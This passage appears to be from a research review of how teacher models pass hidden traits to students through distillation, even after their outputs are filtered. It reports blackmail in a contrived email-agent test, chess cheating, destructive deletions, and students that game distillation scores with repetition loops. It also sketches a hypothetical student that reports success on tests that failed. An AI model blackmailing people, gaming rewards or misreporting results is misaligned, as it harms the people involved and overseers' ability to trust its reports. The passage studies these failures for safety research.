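Evidence from real command-line work is weaker. Dang and colleagues gave one teacher a habit of granting every user full access to files, then rewrote those commands in its traces before training a student on them. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a working command-line environment, the student granted full access first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. The researchers acknowledge that this could be noise.

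### Habits with a trigger

Conditional habits, such as hacking only after noticing a weak test, might be harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained teachers to be destructive only when a particular phrase was present. The teachers partly learned the rule, with destructive rates of 18 to 64% when the phrase was present and 6 to 12% when it was absent. Their students did not learn it, as the phrase changed their destructive rates by one percentage point or less.

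Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Beyond Owls*. Their teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students with the same base model then trained on number sequences the teacher wrote. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on the others.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. The French-speaking teachers followed their rule about 95% of the time, so their students had a stronger habit to inherit. Those students also saw the teacher's token probabilities on 90,000 sequences, while the deletion students saw only sampled text from at most 400 plans. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on sampled text, it didn't answer in French until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. The deletion experiment was probably too small to detect a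 conditional habit, so its null result is weak evidence that such habits aren't inherited.

### What the filter may leave behind

The plans that survived the filter contain no obvious sign of the deletion habit. Dang and colleagues had another model reread them for any hint of disposing of things, and it removed one plan in 1,200. The average destructive rate was 35.5% before this removal and 41.8% after it. One student's rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%, probably because the training was unstable rather than because the removed plan mattered that much.

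The students can't have copied the visible choice of actions either. The deleting teacher's plans that survived filtering used milder actions than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that imitated those choices would have become more cautious.

The filter may have created a signal. Suppose a teacher deletes something whenever a task mentions old data. The filter removes all those plans, so the student never sees old data handled safely. Every remaining plan is harmless, and an auditor that reads them one at a time cannot notice what is missing. In the three main runs, the most heavily filtered data produced the most destructive student. The filter left 64, 245 and 127 plans, and the students' destructive rates were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, respectively.

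This evidence is suggestive at best. Heavier filtering went with more deletion in eight of ten sets of runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109). A teacher with a stronger habit would also lose more plans to the filter and pass on more of the habit, even if the filter had no effect. In the 14B and 32B models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed, so the habit can pass without heavy filtering.

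### Crossing between model families

A developer could avoid inherited habits by choosing a teacher from another family if habits passed only between models that share a base model. This nearly works for number sequences. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's numbers and found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction.

A shared base model makes transfer through numbers much stronger, but some transfer can happen without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student and a Qwen student trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student named them in 57 to 80%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer does not require the teacher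 and student to share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture.

Some habits transfer across families far better through ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The students were smaller and had different base models.

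Tang and Yen tested the students on management decisions in which an operational goal conflicted with human safety. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option in 28% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Qwen2.5-7B avoided it in 31% and 59%, respectively. Every student saw correct answers to the same questions, so neither the topics nor mistakes in the data can explain the gap.

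The effect was smaller when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teachers, and it almost vanished for Granite. The students' willingness to answer harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so the teachers had passed on a specific attitude to risk rather than a general disregard for safety.

Some of the signal was in the exact wording. When Tang and Yen excluded the divergence tokens (about 2% of all tokens) from the loss, the gap shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the gap persisted when a third model paraphrased all the answers, so paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove a habit.

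### Swapping the teacher on fixed prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied traits that had arisen in Gemini without anyone planting them. In June 2026, it described three that distinguished Gemini models from others after SFT:

- **Date confusion** is doubting that the year is really 2026. The researchers asked for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted the responses that expressed doubt.
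- **Blackmail** occurs in a contrived test where an AI agent handling a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage.
- **Negative emotion** is distress in the model's replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model rated its intensity from 0 to 10.

To find out why filtering SFT data often fails to remove such traits, the team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that lacks the traits. One set of answers was Olmo's original data, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the student and the prompts stayed the same, any difference in the results had to come from the answers.

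Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on Olmo's. Its scores generally moved in the same direction as its teacher's, but by different amounts. Students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

The experiment tests several explanations for why filtering fails:

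| Explanation | What it predicts | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait | The trait persists whoever writes the answers | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail |
| Gemini's SFT prompts cause it, or leave the right behaviour unclear | New prompts remove the trait, even with Gemini's answers | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
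| Subliminal learning from a shared base model | The trait needs matching starting weights | Traits passed between Gemini models with different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as it has read that Gemini acts | Gemini's traits appear and disappear together | The three traits behaved differently |
| Mild examples slip past the filter | Harmless-looking answers still lean towards the trait | Still possible |
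| The answers suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | Removing a few answers leaves that impression intact | Still possible |

The evidence against subliminal learning is weaker than it first appears. Different starting weights rule out the mechanism in Cloud and colleagues' theorem, but Tang and Yen's student models picked up an attitude to risk from answers about science even though their base model differed from their teacher's. Ordinary text can evidently carry hidden traits between such models, whether or not this is called subliminal learning.

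### Replacing answers and deleting them

Google DeepMind's most useful result for a developer came from retraining the student after changing only two small groups of prompts: those where either model's answer mentioned a date (7% of the total) and those where either answer involved roleplay (5%).

When researchers replaced Gemini's answers on the date prompts with Olmo's, date confusion disappeared. Doing the same for the roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect on either trait. When the researchers used Gemini's answers only on the selected prompts and Olmo's on all the others, the trait returned.

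These results suggest that the student can learn each trait from more than one part of the data. Gemini's roleplay answers were enough to produce blackmail, and so were its other answers when the data contained no roleplay. Deleting either set therefore left another that could produce the same behavior. Replacing answers with Olmo's worked because it gave the student different examples to follow in the situations that mattered most.

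Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that the student inherits this tendency. This link between roleplay and blackmail is not obvious in advance. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. The prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the models had refused each of them. A filter for blackmail would not be expected to select these prompts.

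An independent researcher repeated the comparison with open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that blackmailed in nearly every run of the test, answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. The student was Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, which blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None of Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
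| Gemma's answers with the roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers with the roleplay answers replaced by Qwen's | 8.7% |

The roleplay prompts made up 4.2% of the data. Replacing their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 2% of its own runs, undid about four-fifths of the increase in blackmail, while deleting them undid none of it. The pattern held even though the student and teacher came from different companies.

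Blackmail did not pass to every student. The pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers. In one transcript, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. Llama-3.2-3B blackmailed in at most one run out of 30, but mainly because it could not handle the test. A weak student's low score may therefore mean only that it lacks the skill to misbehave. In one version of the test, Llama wrote up to 80 emails in the names of various employees and sent none as the agent it was supposed to be.

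### Distress and censorship

The same researcher found that distress could pass from Gemma 3 27B to the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B. A filter removed every answer that a judge model rated 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion, about 5% of the data. The student still averaged 0.68, well above the average for a student of a Llama teacher. Running the judge several times and removing anything it ever flagged discarded twice as much data but lowered the student's average only to 0.63. Most of the distress was mild, though one student wrote that it was losing its mind.

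In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, the student's distress depended little on the teacher. The two experiments used different teachers and students, and Gemma 3 27B shows an unusual amount of distress, which might make its influence as a teacher easier to detect.

Another test checked whether the students were distressed because they had taken on their teacher's identity and the reputation that goes with it. The researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and trained a new student, which no longer identified as Gemma but was just as distressed. Identity can still pass between models, however. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an OLMo model that called itself Claude in more than half of its answers after training on Claude's responses, compared with 2.8% after training on text written by people. Responses from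 Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect, so this transfer also depends on the teacher.

Censorship transferred more strongly across families. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The researcher fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, after removing the 4 of 20,000 answers that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. Llama's denial rate still rose from about 1% to about 35%.

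The researcher then added 660 prompts about China. The denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when an honest teacher did, even though the other 20,000 answers still came from Qwen. As with blackmail, adding good examples on the relevant subject worked where removing bad ones had not.

### When deletion works

In Countdown-Code, deleting the hacked demonstrations did stop one student from learning to hack. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, offer a way to distinguish cases where deletion works from cases where it fails. They ran a small version of Olmo's SFT and tried to remove seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid.

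Deleting the 10% of training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour usually worked no better than deleting 10% at random. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Training on coding problems alone produced every behaviour except refusal, at least to some degree. The researchers' best guess is that SFT mostly brings out an assistant character the model had already learned, so training on almost any conversation can bring out that character's other habits.

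Rosser and Lee's methods did work on a planted problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model rated most suspect, almost all of them financial advice, reduced that rate to zero.

Deleting traces therefore works best when a trait has one identifiable source. This may be true of a teacher that occasionally rewrites a test file, because the trick appears only in the traces where it does so. But if long RL has trained the teacher to prioritize passing tests in everything it does, its traces without hacks may teach the same priority, and those traces would remain after the hacks are deleted.

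### A case where censorship did not pass

In July 2026, the company CTGT reported a result that seems to contradict the Qwen and Llama experiment. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They then tested whether the student had become more censored.

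The test used 152 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair about China and the other about another country. When asked about the Great Leap Forward famine, for example, DeepSeek blamed weather and poor management and gave no death toll. When asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivization and estimated three to five million deaths. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. Subtracting the score for the non-Chinese question separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss difficult subjects.

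DeepSeek's student was not measurably more censored than the original GPT-OSS-120B. On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the average gap was 45.45 points for DeepSeek, 0.43 for the original and −1.39 for the student.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this finding. It builds customized models for banks and other regulated businesses, and its page reporting the result also promotes the accuracy and low cost of its finance model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese teachers, which reduces the conflict, but a company that sells distilled models still benefits if customers worry less about distillation. CTGT published its questions, scoring rubric and code, so others can check the measurement.

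The measurement looks sound, but the training was unlikely to transfer censorship. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, explained that the data contained nothing sensitive about China. He said he had expected no transfer because the two models had different starting weights. The table compares this design with the Qwen experiment.

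| | Qwen to Llama | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | Pretrained model with 3 billion parameters | Finished assistant with 120 billion parameters |
| Training prompts | About 20,000 on varied subjects | A few hundred on finance |
| What the student imitated | Complete answers | Short corrections to its own reasoning |
| Change in censorship | Denial of facts rose from about 1% to 35% | No measurable increase |

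Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A finished assistant already has settled ways of answering political questions, and a few hundred short corrections about finance are unlikely to change them much. A pretrained model has not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant, and Qwen's answers were its main examples of how to do so.

Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that nobody should expect political censorship to pass through finance problems. One of CTGT's researchers replied that this was the point, since a student taught political answers would just be copying them. The experiment is a fair test of narrow fine-tuning, which Gorlla says most companies do, but it does not show that training on a broad range of answers from the same teacher would be safe. Gorlla said CTGT planned to test a student from a Chinese model family next.

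### From these habits to reward hacks

None of the habits that survived filtering in these experiments is a reward hack. Deleting files too readily does not earn an agent a better score, and neither does blackmail, distress, censorship or doubt about the date. Applying the results to reward hacking requires at least three further assumptions.

For reward hacking to survive filtering, the teacher's hacking has to come from a general tendency that also affects its ordinary work, as blackmail apparently came from a tendency to roleplay. The student must also be capable of the hack, unlike the small Llama model that could not follow the blackmail test. And the student has to act on the tendency when a task has a loophole, even if the instructions forbid exploiting it. The deletion students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a student that inherited hacking in the same way might leave the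 tests alone when told to.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a real hack, though only between models with the same base. In their chess task, the agent plays an engine so strong that the agent can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Every win is therefore a reward hack, because it earns the proxy reward without good play. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it try to cheat in nearly every game, and it won 90.6% of its games.

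This teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and three students trained to match its token probabilities on them. On average, the students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students trained on numbers from the unsteered model, or from models with random steering vectors, tried in at most 7.3%, so neither the numbers nor the steering alone explains the increase. The students' increase over the original model's rate of attempts was at least 53% as large as their teacher's.

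The original model could already cheat, so the students may have learned only to do it more often. Students can also pick up a new skill, but less easily. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have learned beforehand. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%. A student trained on the sampled text alone learned the format of the answers but none of the function.

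Dubiński and colleagues tested whether one skill, counting letters, would transfer between model families, and it did not. Within the Qwen family, training a student on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student trained on such answers scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it could learn to count letters from direct examples.

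Attitudes to risk, blackmail and censorship transferred between model families in at least one experiment, but letter counting did not. If reward hacking follows the same pattern, a student from another family could inherit a teacher's inclination to game tests and act on it with tricks it already knows. To test this directly, researchers would need to train a teacher to hack programming tasks through RL, remove or replace the hacks in its outputs, and distill those outputs into a model from a different family.

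## Errors a student adds by overfitting to its teacher

Some students develop faults that their teachers never had. A student may predict the teacher's actions correctly but for the wrong reasons, which becomes a problem once it acts alone. It may also learn to reduce its imitation loss without getting better at the task, in which case the loss is a proxy that the student is hacking.

### Braking when the brake light is on

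*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example, in which a neural network learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is on for almost the whole time the person is braking, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the road. When the network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only when it brakes, so it never starts to brake. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to rely on what is in front of the car, and it drives well.

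Testing the first network on more recordings of the same driver would not expose the problem. Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 video frames, for 20 frames at a time. A network that copies the light is 99% accurate. It is wrong only on the frame where braking starts, which matters most, and the frame just after braking ends.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple games. In Pong, they added a symbol to the screen that showed the expert's previous move. A network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations better than a network without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared a network given the car's past positions with one that was not.

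| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information imitated better and drove worse.

A language model could make the same mistake even if every demonstration it sees is honest. Suppose a teacher always runs the tests, reads the results and reports success only if the tests pass. Outcome filtering then removes every attempt that ended in failure. In the remaining traces, a report of success follows every final test run, so the student can learn to report success after running the tests, even when they fail. If the grader relies on that report, this is a reward hack that the teacher never used. The example is hypothetical, since de Haan and colleagues studied games and simulated control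 tasks.

It is often impossible to tell from demonstrations alone which input caused the expert's action, because the inputs vary together. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these sets. They then choose among the sets by experiment. They either ask the expert what it would do in situations where different sets lead to different actions, or let the network act on different sets and see which earns the most reward. If the reward is flawed, the second method could select a set that leads the network to hack it.

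### How small errors compound

A student's first mistake can take it into a situation its teacher never faced, where it has no example to follow. This is the reason for the $\epsilon T^2$ bound mentioned earlier, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010).

The worst case is a student that never recovers. If it makes its first mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and gets every later step wrong, its expected number of mistakes is

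$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

Suppose a student has a one in ten thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. It would make 0.5 mistakes on average over 100 steps and 48 over 1,000. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.01 over 100 steps and 0.1 over 1,000.

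Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student acts, the expert labels each situation the student reached with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on all the labels so far. The student's extra task loss, compared with the expert's, then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$. Here $T$ is the task's length, $\epsilon$ is now the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert finishes the task. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting a file that the task needs, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.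 On-policy distillation applies the same idea, with the teacher's token probabilities in place of labels.

Imitating a better model can make a language model agent worse. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained students on runs by Gemma 4 31B, which completed 53.1% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After training, the students' completion rates fell from 24.3–43.1% to 15.0–19.1%. Runs by the same teacher did help on another benchmark, so a teacher's success rate alone does not predict whether its runs will be useful for training.

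*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tests recovery more directly. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-14B, varying whether the teacher or the student wrote the history and whether the teacher or the student chose the next action. They restarted all four from the same 100 flawed histories on each of three benchmarks. The version trained on the teacher's corrections of student mistakes recovered most often. The version trained only on the teacher's runs beat the one trained only on the student's runs when both started a task from the beginning, but it was no better at recovering from mistakes.

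Compounding errors could also make a student hack more often than its teacher. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini hacked in roughly a third of the puzzles it failed to solve. If a teacher hacked at that rate and got stuck on 15% of its tasks, it would hack on about 5% of them. A weaker student that copied the habit exactly but got stuck on 45% of the tasks would hack on about 15%. The Countdown-Code students did not show this pattern, since they hardly hacked at all before RL. However, their task had only one step, so errors could not build up.

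### Teacher hacking

A student can also follow its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a student keeps getting better at imitating an imperfect teacher. They call it *teacher hacking* when the student does this by exploiting the teacher's imperfections instead of learning what the teacher got right.

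In ordinary distillation nobody can measure this, because nobody has a perfect model to compare the student with. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore built a chain of three models. The first, the *oracle*, defines what counts as correct. The teacher learns from the oracle's answers, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. This gives two measures of the student's progress:

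$$\text{proxy} = \text{KL}(\pi_T \parallel \pi_S), \qquad \text{true} = \text{KL}(\pi_O \parallel \pi_S),$$

where $\pi_O$ is the oracle. Training reduces the distance to the teacher, but what matters is the distance to the oracle. Teacher hacking occurs when the first falls while the second rises.

In the main experiment, a T5-base student learned to summarize news articles from a larger T5-large teacher. The student made 50 passes through a fixed set of summaries that the teacher had written. At first it moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle. It then kept moving closer to the teacher but moved away from the oracle, so a plot of one distance against the other is U-shaped.

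Treating the three models as points in space shows how this is possible. If $s$, $t$ and $o$ are the positions of student, teacher and oracle, then

$$\lVert s-o \rVert^2 = \lVert s-t \rVert^2 + \lVert t-o \rVert^2 + 2\,(s-t)\cdot(t-o).$$

The last term can be negative, so a student can be closer to the oracle than its teacher is. If the student is halfway between the oracle and the teacher, moving any closer to the teacher takes it further from the oracle.

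Teacher hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also gets worse at matching the teacher on held-out prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues saw signs of ordinary overfitting when a still smaller student, T5-small, learned from T5-large. In the main experiment, the student kept getting better at matching the teacher on held-out prompts, so a developer without an oracle would have seen only improvement.

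Such a developer could still use the shape of the curves as a warning. When the student trained on fresh data, its distance to the teacher fell as a power of training time, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Teacher hacking appeared when the curve for fixed data departed from that line.

### Why fixed data causes it

To find the cause, Tiapkin and colleagues kept the models and the loss the same and changed only where the answers came from. With fixed data, the student saw the same teacher answers on every pass. In two other versions, either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each batch. Teacher hacking occurred only with the fixed data. This also held for translation and instruction following, and when they replaced the forward KL with the reverse KL or a symmetric alternative.

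The geometry above cannot explain this by itself, because it applies to fresh data too, so reusing the answers must matter. A student that sees the same answer to a prompt 50 times can fit the details of that answer instead of the range of answers the teacher might give.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers kept the dataset the same size but used half or a fifth of the prompts, with two or five answers to each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Using fewer prompts made almost no difference for translation, perhaps because those prompts were short and similar. In the second test, the researchers kept all the prompts and collected two or three answers to each, which brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

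Students that made only one to three passes over their training data showed no teacher hacking, so the risk is mainly for developers who reuse a small dataset many times. Strict filtering can leave very few examples, such as the 146 in the perfect-labels experiment, which gives developers more reason to reuse them. Training much longer on those honest answers might eventually reduce hacking, but with so little data the student could also acquire new faults.

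These results concern distances between models, not reward hacks. The T5 models are also very small and old, and 50 passes is far more than most developers would use. The experiment is useful mainly because it separates the proxy from the true goal, which is rarely possible in distillation.

### The teacher's score as a reward

Tiapkin and colleagues found no teacher hacking when the student wrote the answers. Later research into on-policy distillation found a different problem, which arises because the student's text affects the scores the teacher gives it.

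For a history $h$ and next token $a$, the reverse KL can be written as

$$\text{KL}(\pi_S \parallel \pi_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\left[\log \pi_T(a \mid h)\right] - H(\pi_S),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the student's choices are. Minimising this is the same as RL with a reward of $\log \pi_T(a \mid h)$ and a bonus for variety. The teacher plays the part of the reward model, and the student chooses the histories on which the teacher has to judge.

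Thinking Machines Lab's description of reverse KL as "unhackable" applies to the divergence over whole responses. Most implementations instead score each token given the text before it, and the result depends on whether they add or average those scores. Suppose a student falls into a repetitive loop. The first step into the loop gets a penalty of 10, because the teacher would rarely take it, but the next 1,000 tokens are so predictable that each adds only 0.0004. The total is 10.4 and the average is about 0.01. An honest answer of 100 tokens with a penalty of 0.05 each has a total of 5 and an average of 0.05. Training that minimizes the average therefore favors the loop, even though its total penalty is about twice as large.

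Summing token scores creates a different shortcut. The student usually gives its own tokens a higher probability than the teacher does, so most scores are negative and a shorter answer tends to have a higher total. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports that students exploit length both by cutting answers short and by padding them. Its remedies limit extreme token scores by capping them or compressing them on a logarithmic scale.

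### Loops that the teacher continues

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, examined how repetition lowers the divergence. They gave a student the same mathematics prompts at different points in its on-policy training, and the share of its responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

The researchers then isolated the repeating phrase from loops the student had written and built prefixes that contained it different numbers of times. They compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the same text after each prefix. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. The teacher also became more certain about what would come next. When it continued the student's loops by always choosing its most likely token, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

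The teacher reasonably predicts that a phrase that has appeared sixteen times will probably appear again. But its score measures how likely the text is to continue this way, while the developer cares whether the text is good. The student can therefore get a nearly perfect score for an answer that solves nothing. If the teacher's score is the proxy reward, this is a reward hack, even though the teacher would not have written the loop itself.

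Tasks with many turns show the opposite pattern. *TCOD* (2026) found that the divergence between student and teacher grows with each turn as the student's errors accumulate. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that even with longer training, the teacher rates later turns as less and less likely. To counter this, the second paper has the teacher take some turns early in training and gradually hands them over to the student. Divergence can rise when an agent's errors accumulate and fall when a model gets stuck repeating itself, so its size is a poor guide to response quality.

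One explanation for a teacher's bad scores late in a task is that the student has led it into situations it cannot handle. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this by letting the teacher take over late in the student's attempts, at the points where the two models disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from those points than the student had. The teacher could still act competently, so its competence does not guarantee useful scores for the student's actions.

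### One success and one collapse

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a run that worked with one that failed. In the run that worked, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B and the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that JustRL's developers had trained with RL to make the teacher. In the run that failed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model. The table shows the models' results on competition mathematics.

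| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taught by JustRL-1.5B** | | | |
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.8% |
| Severe repetition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Taught by Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Correct answers | 0.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 4.1% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Severe repetition | 4.2% | 38.0% | 0% |

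The first student gained 16.2 percentage points. The second gained 5.2, but almost all of its responses ran until they hit the length limit. Its training loss had fallen as smoothly as the first student's, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve.

The cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted each original student's responses into ten groups by the teacher's average score. The teacher JustRL-1.5B scored shorter, more often correct responses highest, while the teacher Qwen3-4B favored long, repetitive responses that were almost never correct. Such repetitive responses were rare at first, but training made them more common. A developer could run the same test on any teacher before training by scoring one batch of responses.

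Even successful training did not teach the student to solve new kinds of problem. After drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem and checking doubtful solutions by hand, Cui and colleagues found no competition problem that the trained students could solve and the original model could not. The original model had solved 73 problems at least once, and students of two different teachers solved 65 and 63 of them. Training improved how often the students succeeded on each problem. If hacks follow this pattern, on-policy distillation would make a student more likely to use tricks it already knows, and would seldom teach it a new one.

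### Repairs for the collapse

Cui and colleagues tried two repairs with the Qwen3-4B teacher. The first was *masking*, which leaves responses that reach the length limit out of the loss. The student began to degenerate, then recovered. It averaged 13.24% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 10.16% without masking, even though only about a tenth of its responses still counted towards training. With two larger teachers, masking added 0.51 and 2.58 points.

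The second repair was to warm up the student with SFT before on-policy training. This student rarely wrote long, repetitive responses, so the teacher's scores had little to amplify, and it never collapsed. It reached 16.38%, though it also started higher than the other students.

Both repairs have limits against more ordinary reward hacks. Masking worked because any program can tell when a response has hit the length limit. A student that rewrites a test file may finish before the limit, and a length check would then miss the hack. A warm-up on a teacher's traces can introduce hacks that the student would not have tried, as it did in Countdown-Code, so a developer who uses it to prevent one kind of hacking needs to check the traces for others.

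Yu and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, TIDE, ignores positions where the two models already agree and trains on the 20% with the largest mismatch in each direction:

- **The student overuses a token.** Standard training penalizes it by $a = \log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$, which has no lower limit, so a few tokens can dominate an update. TIDE uses $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which is almost the same for small mismatches but never falls below $-2$.
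- **The student neglects a token.** Standard training cannot reinforce a token that the student never samples. TIDE directly raises the probability of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, standard on-policy distillation did not improve average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, which stayed at 6.9%. TIDE raised it to 20.3% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. With a better-matched teacher and student, TIDE beat the standard method by only one percentage point.

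TIDE also removes a safeguard of on-policy training, because it reinforces the teacher's preferred tokens whether or not the student would have written them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a locally reliable teacher. If the teacher would edit the tests at some point in a task, TIDE could train the student to do the same.

### Checking the teacher against the outcome

None of these repairs looks at whether the student's answer was right. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, use that information to decide which of the teacher's scores to trust. Their method is called reward-aligned on-policy distillation. For each attempt $\tau$ at a question $q$, they average the teacher's scores over the whole attempt:

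$$G = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\log\frac{\pi_T(\tau \mid q)}{\pi_S(\tau \mid q)}.$$

If $G$ is positive, the teacher finds the attempt likelier than the student does, and training as a whole pushes the student towards it. If $G$ is negative, training pushes the student away. An automatic check then sets $R$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and training keeps the attempt only if

$$(2R-1)\,G \ge 0.$$

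This drops correct attempts that the teacher's scores discourage and incorrect attempts that they encourage. Everything else goes through ordinary on-policy distillation.

The rule discarded an average of 48.63% of attempts in a Qwen3 experiment and 68.23% in one with DeepSeek-R1 models, but accuracy was still higher than with standard on-policy distillation. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.43% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.34% for the standard method. A 4B student averaged 58.97% over three programming benchmarks, compared with 55.04%. Dropping only one of the two kinds of conflict raised the mathematics average much less, to 45.31% or 45.83% depending on the kind.

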